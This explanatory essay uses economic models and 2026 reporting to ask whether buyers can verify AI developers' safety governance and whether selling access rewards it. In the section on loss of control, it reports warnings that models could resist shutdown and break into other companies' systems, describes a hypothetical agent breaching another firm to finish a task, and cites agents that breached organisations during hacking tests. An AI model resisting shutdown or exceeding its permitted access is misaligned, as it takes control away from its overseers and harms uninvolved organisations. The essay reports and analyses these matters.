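# Can buyers verify an AI developer's safety governance, and does selling access reward good governance?

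## What does a buyer need to know about how an AI developer governs itself?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell access to them. Their buyers include software firms that build products on the models, organisations that use them in daily work, governments and individual consumers. The developers write, apply and revise most of the safety rules that bind them. A developer's safety governance consists of the rules, people and procedures by which it decides what to train, use internally, release, restrict or stop. This raises the questions of how much of that governance a buyer can check and whether income from sales gives a developer any reason to govern itself well.

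Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts discharge letters and answers doctors' questions about patients' records. It is buying model behaviour, uptime and data protection. To test behaviour, it can give each candidate model several hundred old cases and have its own doctors mark the drafts. For uptime, it can write hours of service into the contract and claim money back when the model is down. Data protection is harder to check because the hospital can't see the developer's servers, but the developer's promise not to train on the hospital's records is specific, and the hospital can sue if the developer breaks it.

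A hospital that tests a model on old discharge letters also relies on decisions and practices at the developer that the test doesn't reveal. Someone there decided that the model was ready for sale, perhaps a week before a competitor's launch. The developer may be using a more capable model inside the company (internal deployment), with wider permissions than the version it sells. Its engineers guard the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with a copy run the model. When something goes wrong at another customer, the developer decides whether to investigate and whom to tell. A bank choosing a model to help with loan applications is in the same position as the hospital.

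Even if the hospital only wants letters, it depends on the developer's future release decisions, because the developer will probably alter or replace the model during the contract. A good product is also no proof that the company behind it is well governed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, describes how a check of one product can be accurate and still mislead. A developer keeps many models at once, including unfinished versions, previews for partners and internal tools, and a favourable result on the hospital's version is not evidence about the others. The public service may have sound log-ins and abuse monitoring while the systems that store the weights are comparatively exposed, and a thief with the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. By the paper's count, at least two leading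 developers have already lost research-related intellectual property to theft.

### The parts of safety governance

Developers organise these matters differently, but the working parts are much the same:

- The safety framework is the developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards.
- Capability thresholds mark the points at which stronger safeguards become compulsory, for instance when a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon.
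- The release decision settles whether a model goes on sale, to whom and with what restrictions.
- Board oversight gives directors regular reports on safety and, where it has force, the power to overrule management.
- Internal monitoring records how customers and the developer's own staff use the models, and raises an alarm when a use looks dangerous.
- Security protects the weights, the training systems and customers' data against theft and tampering.
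- Incident handling determines who investigates a failure, who can shut a system down and who hears about it.
- Channels for staff concerns allow an engineer who thinks a test was rushed to take the matter past her own manager.

Outside checks cover these parts unevenly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that, as of December 2025, developers were commissioning outside tests of particular model capabilities and obtaining security certificates. They found little evidence that anyone outside was checking company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks, and they judged that external assurance largely did not reach the risks from using advanced models internally before release. The hospital therefore had the most outside evidence about the model's capabilities, which it could already partly test itself.

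In nearly all of these parts, the seller writes the rules, judges whether it has followed them, and can change them. For example, a test team may report that a model is close to a capability threshold. The company can then launch on time unless it decides that the model has crossed the threshold, in which case it must add safeguards and may lose weeks of sales. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date.

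A developer with a conflict of interest can still judge its models soundly. It knows them better than anyone else does, and some developers may well accept delay when their test results justify it. But a buyer cannot tell whether a developer interpreted a result honestly or in the way that suited it, since in either case the developer will announce that the model fell below the threshold.

### Qualities that a buyer cannot judge

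Economists classify a product's qualities by whether and when a buyer can judge them. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restated his 1970 distinction between search qualities, which a consumer can determine by inspection before buying, and experience qualities, which she cannot. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of canned tuna is an experience quality. The consumer's main influence over the seller of an experience good is her choice whether to buy it again. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even after using the product. Their typical case is repair work, where the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

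For the hospital, the price and the existence of a published safety framework are search qualities. How well the model drafts letters is an experience quality, though a trial lets the hospital learn much of this before it buys. Whether the developer followed its framework when it released the model is a credence quality, because the letters will read the same either way.

Years of trouble-free use are only weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of having its weights stolen, a careless one has a 5% chance, and any theft becomes public. If a hospital initially thinks its supplier is equally likely to be careful or careless, five years without a theft should raise its estimate that the supplier is careful from 50% to only about 55%. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any failure that is rare even among careless developers.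 A publicized theft would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late to guide the purchase. Governance is therefore mostly a credence quality, though a document or a public failure sometimes gives buyers some evidence.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses a narrower definition, in which a credence good is one where the expert seller knows better than the customer which quality the customer needs. The paper begins with the common advice to have a mechanic put the old part in the boot of the car. The old part proves that the mechanic replaced something, but only a customer who can read the wear on it can tell whether the replacement was necessary. The narrower definition also fits AI governance, because even a hospital with full access to a developer's security arrangements might not know how much security is enough.

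In their model, sellers in such markets have reason to deal honestly if three conditions hold: customers are alike; it is wasteful to get the diagnosis from one expert and the treatment from another; and either the customer can verify what the seller did or the law makes the seller liable for an inadequate job. Every earlier model of credence goods they reviewed had assumed verification or liability, openly or tacitly. A buyer of AI cannot take either for granted. It does not see the release meeting, and to hold the developer liable it would have to connect a later harm to a lapse inside the company.

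### How careful sellers can lose the market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines what happens to sellers of good quality when buyers cannot recognise it. A "lemon" is an American term for a bad car. For example, suppose half the developers in a market are careful and half are careless. A year's access from a careful developer is worth $100,000 to the hospital, while access from a careless one is worth $50,000 because of the trouble it may bring. Supplying that access costs the careful developer $80,000 and the careless one $40,000.

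The hospital cannot tell careful developers from the others, so it will pay at most the average value, $75,000. Careful developers would lose $5,000 on every contract at that price, so they leave. The hospital realises who remains and lowers its offer to at most $50,000. If it could tell the two kinds apart, both could sell at a price that suited everyone. Instead, each contract that a careful developer would have signed is a lost gain of $20,000, the difference between its value to the hospital and the cost of supplying it.

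With these figures, careful developers can stay in the market as long as they make up at least 60% of it. At 70%, the hospital would pay up to $85,000, which leaves a careful developer a profit of $5,000 and a careless one $45,000. A careful developer could then raise its profit ninefold by quietly cutting its governance while staying in the market. This form of the problem fits AI best. Akerlof traced the general problem to buyers judging by an average, which means the return on good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group and very little goes to the seller who paid for it.

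His own model reaches a harsher result, in which no cars are sold at any price. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars have a quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which buyers value at three-quarters of *p*, so they refuse to buy.

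The market for AI models is unlikely to vanish in this way, because it has few sellers, they are well known, and buyers can observe much of what they are paying for. Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name works because disappointed customers can stop buying, but they must first find out that something was wrong. The hospital is likely to notice if its letters are poor, but unlikely to learn that a developer handled a release decision badly. The argument also depends on buyers valuing the hidden quality, which they may not do if the harm from bad governance would fall on outsiders.

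*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided over ten rounds whether to delegate a task to an AI system chosen from a pool that contained some poor ones. Without information on quality, participants used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common, so many did not withdraw as quality fell, contrary to the lemons model. Showing them an accuracy score, while hiding a second measure of quality, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. This result is encouraging for partial disclosure, but participants learned how good the system had been after each use, whereas buyers seldom learn how good a developer's governance has been.

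Two groups of reformers apply the lemons argument to AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that responsible developers spend more on safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims and spend less. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, who want independent certificates for AI systems, make the same argument about spending on responsible practice in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). In a survey they cite of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey suggests that investors who would like to reward good practice have trouble recognising it. It does not show that careful developers have lost customers, and both groups are using the argument to support remedies they propose.

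### Four things to verify

Whether a developer is "well governed" is really several questions, and evidence that answers one may be useless for another. For example, a developer might have a rule that it won't sell any model above a certain threshold for biological risk until an outside team has tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards.

If the hospital wants to verify that the rule exists, a published document is enough, provided it states a duty rather than an aspiration.

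To check whether the developer follows the rule, the hospital needs records it does not normally see: when the outside team did its work, which version of the model it had, what it found and who then approved the sale. The developer's own statement that it complied is some evidence, but the developer has a conflict of interest.

The rule may also be inadequate. A developer could follow it fully even if it gives the outside team only two days and sets a threshold so high that no model reaches it. Judging whether the rule is adequate takes expertise and a standard to compare it with. Experts disagree about how much protection a given danger requires, and complete records of compliance would not resolve that disagreement.

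Finally, the hospital needs to know whether the rule will last. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a three-year contract would span about ten releases, and the developer would decide on each under whatever rule was then in force. They consider governance the most stable thing an auditor might examine, since committees and lines of authority change less often than models do. Papakonstantinou and colleagues are less confident. They argue that a company can scale back its internal governance without outsiders seeing much of the change. As examples, they say that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety functions. These cases did become public, and a reorganisation does not by itself prove that less safety work was done. Both views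 can be right, because a committee may stay on the organisation chart for years after losing the staff who made it useful.

The importance of each of the four depends on the purchase. A hospital running a three-month pilot can give little thought to whether the rules will last. A hospital that is about to build its patient records around a single supplier, and would need years to switch, should probably care more about whether the rules will last than about anything in the current version of the framework.

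## Why might selling access reward good safety governance?

The commercial case for safety is that customers will leave a developer whose models fail them, which gives developers a reason to be careful even if nobody requires it. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, often makes this argument.

### The case that developers make

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argues that customers care about safety and reliability as well as capability. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She likened a carmaker's crash-test studies to the reports Anthropic publishes on its models' limits and on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. A buyer may trust a carmaker more after learning that it improved a car following a crash test, even if the footage of the test looks bad. In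 her view, Anthropic sets something close to a minimum safety standard through the products it sells.

Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has given a reason why safety and quality might overlap. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he described AI models as unpredictable statistical systems that developers "grow" more than they build, which makes them hard to control. If so, some safety work also improves the product. For example, a hospital has good reason to pay more for a model that doesn't invent drug doses.

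He also expects one careful developer to change the others. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports his argument that the company's way of competing can start a "race to the top". The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes the steps: a developer shows that it can lead the market while putting safety first, customers begin to choose it for that reason, and its rivals have to match it. The essay questions whether this is enough, but accepts that it works for faults customers notice. When it was written, both OpenAI and Anthropic had trustworthiness problems with their models that neither company wanted. One chief executive had posted on a Sunday that fixes were coming "asap, some today". Once either company found a fix, the other would be under pressure to follow.

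A developer also has a lot of repeat business to lose. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) summarises the customer figures in the filing. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Customers from the earlier year were together spending about nine times as much. If a scandal drove such customers away, Anthropic would lose their current contracts and the growth it expects from them.

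Anthropic warned investors that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its financial results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Such warnings are weak evidence, because companies disclose even unlikely risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. The customer figures are better evidence that Anthropic has much to lose, though they don't show that customers chose it for its safety.

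Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the incentives work against good safety governance. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). He and the Amodeis disagree about whether a developer gains more from keeping customers or from cutting corners. Economists have worked out conditions under which it gains more from keeping customers.

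### What a good reputation must be worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will keep a promise that no court enforces. They assumed that the seller cares only about money and that a cheated buyer tells every other buyer before the next purchase. Even then, the seller may cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good quality, because it makes no profit from honest sales and loses nothing by cheating once and leaving. It will keep its promise only if the price includes a profit margin and the future margins are worth more to it than the one-time saving from cheating. Klein and Leffler traced the idea to Adam Smith, who wrote that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

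The condition is simple for a seller with fixed output and constant costs. Let *p* be the price, c_H the cost of careful supply, c_L the cost of careless supply and *r* the interest rate per period. A careful seller earns p − c_H in every period, which is worth (p − c_H)/r today. A seller that cheats earns p − c_L once, at the end of the first period, which is worth (p − c_L)/(1 + r). Careful supply pays at least as well if

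p ≥ c_H + r(c_H − c_L)

The last term is the premium buyers must pay above the cost of careful supply. Carl Shapiro derived the same formula in 1983 and explained why the premium need not attract endless new sellers. A newcomer has to sell good quality at a loss until buyers trust it, and the premium is the return on that investment.

Klein and Leffler were writing about qualities that buyers discover by using the product. They noted that the premium would have to be higher if news travelled less well among buyers, but didn't calculate how much higher. The following extension, which isn't in their paper, makes that calculation for a quality such as governance, which may stay hidden for years. Suppose that carelessness comes to light with probability *q* in each period, and that every customer then leaves. A developer that is careless until someone catches it can expect earnings worth (p −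 c_L)/(r + q) today. Careful supply pays at least as well if

p ≥ c_H + (r/q)(c_H − c_L)

For example, suppose careful supply costs 10 more per year than careless supply and the interest rate is 10%. If carelessness is always discovered within the year, a premium of 1 is enough. If the chance of discovery is 5% a year, the premium must be 20, and if it is 1%, the premium must be 100. The required premium equals simple interest on the yearly saving over the average wait for discovery, which is 20 years at a 5% chance and 100 years at 1%.

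A buyer may be unwilling to pay that much. In the earlier hospital example, a year's access cost a careful developer $80,000 to provide and a careless one $40,000, and access from a careful developer was worth $100,000 to the hospital. The hospital would therefore pay a premium of at most $20,000 over the careful developer's cost. At 10% interest, reputation can keep the developer careful only if carelessness has at least a 20% chance of being discovered each year. If the chance were 5%, the developer would need a price of $160,000 to stay careful.

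Bad luck raises the required premium further. In the earlier example of stolen model weights, the yearly chance of theft was 1% for a careful developer and 5% for a careless one. If customers abandon any developer that suffers a theft, a careful developer can lose them too, so it gains less from being careful. The premium needed for a cost gap of 10 then rises from 20 to 27.5. If instead only half of the customers leave after a discovery, the premium doubles from 20 to 40.

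Growth works in the developer's favour. If sales grow by 5% a year, the developer has more future business at stake, and the premium falls from 20 to about 9.5. This is the best argument a fast-growing company such as Anthropic can make in response to the arithmetic. But growth can also widen the cost gap, because the cost of careful supply includes the sales a developer loses when it delays a launch. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. Delaying a new model by a month is expensive for such a company.

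It is uncertain whether developers earn a large enough premium. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic's third quarter. If we very roughly treat this margin as the premium, and assume flat sales, 10% interest and a 5% yearly chance of being caught skimping on care, the premium would protect extra spending on care worth only about 5.5% of revenue. The margin may also come under pressure. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September 2026, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July, and that free downloadable models trail the paid ones by only about four months. Falling prices don't prove that margins are falling, since the cost of running models may be falling too. But a developer will find it hard to charge extra for care that customers can't see when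 a similar model is available for much less.

Klein and Leffler found that investments a seller can't recover may partly substitute for a high price. A seller that has sunk money into a business loses the return on it if customers leave. Yeni Şafak puts the commitments Anthropic has made since late 2025 to rent chips and servers at $417 billion or more, which the company must pay whatever happens to its sales. It could perhaps let others use some of that capacity, but losing its customers would still be ruinous. These commitments also give it a reason to release new models quickly.

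Some managers may also care about safety for its own sake, a possibility Klein and Leffler excluded by assumption. A company that puts some value on safety itself needs a smaller premium to stay careful. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and describes a trust, run by people with no financial stake, that can generally elect a majority of the board. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz nonetheless thought that Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

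### How access fees can pay for safety

A different model deals with safety that customers can see. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one developer that sells access to several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies that want a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money, but it may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then pays through lost reputation or a fine. The developer bears none of these costs directly. Events happen in this order:

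1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety, for instance by collecting more data and training the model on it.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

The argument works backwards from the last step. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Each agency therefore has a target level of safety, and at the third step it adds whatever safety the developer's training did not provide. A safer model leaves the agency less to add, so it is willing to pay more for access. Bargaining gives the developer a share of the agency's gain, and the developer invests in safety because it expects the higher fee.

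The developer pays the full cost of its investment but receives only part of the benefit, so it invests too little. Suppose there are 20 agencies, each wants to reach a safety level of 12, and a unit of safety training costs 1 whoever does it. The developer's training is less relevant to bookings than an agency's own, so an investment of 25 is worth 5 to each agency and an investment of 100 is worth 10. (These values are the square roots of the investments, which corresponds to a "transferability" of 0.5 in Tsoy's model.) Raising the investment from 25 to 100 would cost the developer 75 and save the agencies 100 in total, so the industry would gain 25. But if the developer and the agencies split the gains equally, the developer's fees would rise by only 50. The developer therefore stops at 25, a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry.

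When the agencies pay a flat subscription and also invest in safety themselves, the developer invests a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the amount that is best for the industry, where φ is the developer's bargaining power (its share of the gains) and ρ is the transferability of its training. If both are 0.5, the fraction is 0.25. Tsoy counts a model's initial safety as one unit of investment, so the newly added part is slightly under a quarter. As a group, the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately and would rather let the others pay.

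The chatbots in this example would be no safer if the developer invested more. When the developer invests 25, each agency adds 7 units to reach 12, and when it invests 100, each agency adds 2. The shortfall wastes money because 20 agencies repeat work that the developer could do once. The developer's choice affects the final level of safety only if it invests so much that the agencies add nothing. It may then invest too little or too much from the industry's point of view, since competition between the agencies can make each of them value safety more than is good for their combined profits.

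How much a developer invests depends heavily on its bargaining power. A developer that kept 80% of the gains would invest 64% of the best amount, and one that kept 40% would invest 16%. Large customers can usually bargain harder, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two business clients account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

Charging by use makes the shortfall worse. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's revenue is largely consumption-based, meaning customers pay for the amount of text the models process rather than a flat fee. In Tsoy's model, such a fee raises an agency's cost per booking, which reduces what the developer can gain from a safer AI model. If the 20 agencies offer fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the developer's investment falls from 25% of the best amount to about 15%.

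### Does the model apply to governance?

Tsoy's agencies know how much the developer has invested before they bargain. That assumption is reasonable for bad advice about cancellations, which an agency can look for by testing the chatbot. If the agencies couldn't see the investment, they would pay the same fee whether the developer had invested 25 or nothing, so the developer would do better to invest nothing. The agencies would foresee this and offer to pay only for an untrained model. Similarly, a hospital can't see how well its supplier guards the model's weights or whether it makes a release decision honestly. The hospital's fee can't rise with the quality of either, so the supplier's main commercial reason to do them well is fear of discovery, which depends on *q*.

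Tsoy also assumes that further investment in safety never makes the model less useful. Yeni Şafak reports, though, that Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that don't accept similar constraints.

In the main version of the model, the agencies pay for all accidents. In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable too. If the law moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer, investment doesn't change, because the developer recovers the money through higher fees. If the law creates additional liability, accidents become more expensive, which encourages investment, but the whole business becomes less profitable, which discourages it. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

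Another appendix adds rival developers. An agency that can switch to a rival will bargain for a lower fee, but it still values a safer model just as much, so investment stays the same. This result requires some switching cost, because without one the rivals would cut their fees until none made a profit. Competition therefore does little harm to safety that customers can see, but it is more dangerous to hidden governance, because Klein and Leffler's seller stays honest only while it earns a margin worth protecting. Agencies that instead use a free downloadable model generally end up with less safety overall, because they no longer benefit from a developer's investment.

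Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer as a developer trains on more data. There is no reason to expect the theft of an AI system's weights, or the system's use to make a weapon, to become rarer in the same way, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer. Safety thresholds and release decisions exist largely to prevent such events. Tsoy's result therefore supports Daniela Amodei's claim as it applies to the product's reliability, but gives little support for extending it to the developer's governance.

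### When a weak safety rule backfires

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces investment as long as everyone stays in the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a different result. Its model also has a developer, which works on the technology first, and a specialist firm, which adapts it for a particular use. The two agree on how to divide the revenue before either invests. Each then adds to the product's safety, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount added. Safer products bring in more revenue.

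Here is a simple example, with invented figures, of how a rule can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety earns 4 in revenue, which two companies have agreed to split equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without a rule, each company adds one unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company makes a profit of 3.

Suppose the law requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to sell a product with a safety level of at least 1.6. The developer can then stop investing in safety. The specialist will bring the product up to 1.6 by itself, since it still makes a profit of 0.64, and the developer earns 3.2, which is more than before. The rule has reduced safety from 2 to 1.6 and moved most of the cost to the specialist. A minimum of 1.4 would not have reduced safety, because the developer would earn only 2.8 by stopping and would prefer to keep investing. Laufer and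 colleagues find that a rule like this can backfire whenever, without it, the developer would invest something in safety and the specialist would make a profit.

Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the law requires the developer to add at least 1.2 units of safety and the specialist to deliver at least 2.4, safety rises to 2.4 and each company's profit rises from 3 to 3.36. Both gain because each had been investing too little. A company that adds a unit of safety pays the whole cost but shares the revenue, so neither will add more unless it can rely on the other to do the same, which the rules make possible.

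Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably explains much of it. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fee after investing, so it earns more if its work saves the customer the expense of meeting a legal minimum. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the two have already fixed their shares by then, so the developer gains nothing by saving the customer money. A hospital with a three-year contract at a fixed price is closer to Laufer and colleagues' model, because further safety work can't raise the developer's fee until the contract is renewed. A hospital that pays month by month and could leave is closer to Tsoy's.

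## Where do buyers' interests depart from safety?

Much of the harm that safety governance is meant to prevent is an externality, meaning that it falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Better information doesn't solve this problem. Even if a hospital could watch every release meeting at its AI supplier, it would pay only for the protection it wanted for itself, and most of a safeguard's benefit may go to other people.

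### A safeguard that buyers won't pay for

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 10 and prevents expected harm (the size of the possible harm times its probability) of 100. Buyers would bear 4 of that harm and outsiders 96. Buyers will therefore pay at most 4 more for a model with the safeguard, so a developer that adds it loses at least 6. Society would gain 90 from the safeguard, but a developer that cares only about profit would leave it out.

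Buyers would have to bear at least 10 of the harm before their payments could cover the cost. If the developer captures only half of buyers' gains, as it may when bargaining over access fees in Tsoy's model, buyers would have to bear 20. Even the figure of 4 may be too high for a harm that affects the general public. A hospital's exposure to an engineered epidemic hardly depends on which developer it pays, so the hospital has little reason to pay extra for a careful one.

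Misuse is one case where buyers' interests can depart from safety. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power company, the victims may have no dealings with the developer. The criminal is also a customer, and would prefer that no filter blocked such requests. Honest customers gain little from such a filter, and they lose something when it also blocks legitimate requests, such as a doctor's question about poisons.

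Loss of control means a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors that its models could resist shutdown or get into other companies' systems. A customer's agent might finish its task even though it broke into another company's systems and harmed that company.

A developer's internal use of its models can cause harm without any sale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while being tested for hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Customers could respond only afterwards, by taking their business elsewhere.

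Customers may reward a developer's risky internal use of its models, because it can produce better models sooner. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as a plan to have AI systems build their successors and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. CBS News reports that Anthropic also acknowledged new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

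### When the damage is larger than the company

The law can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It will therefore reject a $2 billion safeguard that would remove the danger completely. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Reputation has a similar limit, since losing customers can cost a company only its future profits.

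A richer company has more to lose. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion in October 2026, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* gives two inconsistent market values for November, both above $1 trillion. Anthropic therefore has reason to fear even very large damages claims, although its market value would probably collapse just when victims needed the money. No amount of money would cover the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic described in its filing.

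### Rewarding what buyers can measure

Buyers' rewards can also do harm by drawing a developer's effort away from work that buyers can't see. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) by considering an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Teachers paid for test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

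In a simplified example with invented figures, a developer's managers will do 10 units of safety work without any special reward, and they don't mind how they divide it. Buyers can see some of the work, such as reducing wrong answers, but not the rest, such as guarding the model's weights. Each kind is worth little without the other, so we can multiply the two amounts to get the total value. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25.

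Now buyers start paying 2 for each unit of visible work. Beyond 10 units in total, each further unit takes the managers more effort than the last, and at 12 units the extra effort just offsets the payment. So they raise their total to 12, all of it visible. The developer is doing more safety work than before, but the value falls to 12 × 0 = 0.

This result is extreme because the managers treat the two kinds of work as perfect substitutes. Holmström and Milgrom's general formula for the best bonus on the visible task, when nobody can measure the hidden one, is

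α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value of one more unit of visible work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of hidden work. The C terms describe how the worker's costs rise with effort, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of hidden work that each unit of visible work displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus when the worker dislikes risk (*r*) and the measurement is noisy (σ²). If a unit of visible work is worth 3, a unit of hidden work is worth 5, and each visible unit displaces 0.6 of a hidden one, the numerator is 3 − (5 × 0.6) = 0, so the best bonus is zero.

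A bonus for visible work increases hidden work, instead of reducing it, if one kind of work makes the other easier. For example, better records of what a model does may help engineers both to fix wrong answers and to spot a thief.

An employer who sees effort going to the wrong task can reduce the bonus or give the two tasks to different people. A hospital has no such control over the market, where each buyer picks the model that scores best. A developer can still protect work that buyers can't see by not giving sales targets to the people who do it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe a related problem in chatbots, which tend to tell users what they want to hear. This raises satisfaction scores but makes the answers less reliable.

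### The Defense Department dispute

Some buyers want developers to remove safeguards. The US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading developer to put models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

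Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the appeals court's opinion, describes how the dispute began. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Hegseth and President Trump announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

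The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, a federal court in California set aside one designation because the statute covered sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

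On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

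On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court rules otherwise, the Defense Department can keep excluding Claude, though the judgment does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department had fast-tracked moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and was set to finish by October.

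The two limits would protect people under surveillance or in a weapon's path, not the buyer. For the department, a refusal by the model is a defect that could endanger an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the court cited cases in which Claude had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved them. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still complaining about the terms of service in November. "They don't want to do the things that we need them to do," he said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan account. He described limits on battlefield management and weapons development, which are wider than the two in the court record.

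Losing the department's own business cost Anthropic little, since government agencies provided less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The ban on contractors is much broader, and the company warned investors of possible "material revenue losses". Anthropic claims it has lost billions of dollars in business, Adevărul reports, but no court has confirmed the figure. Seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that developers can't keep safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

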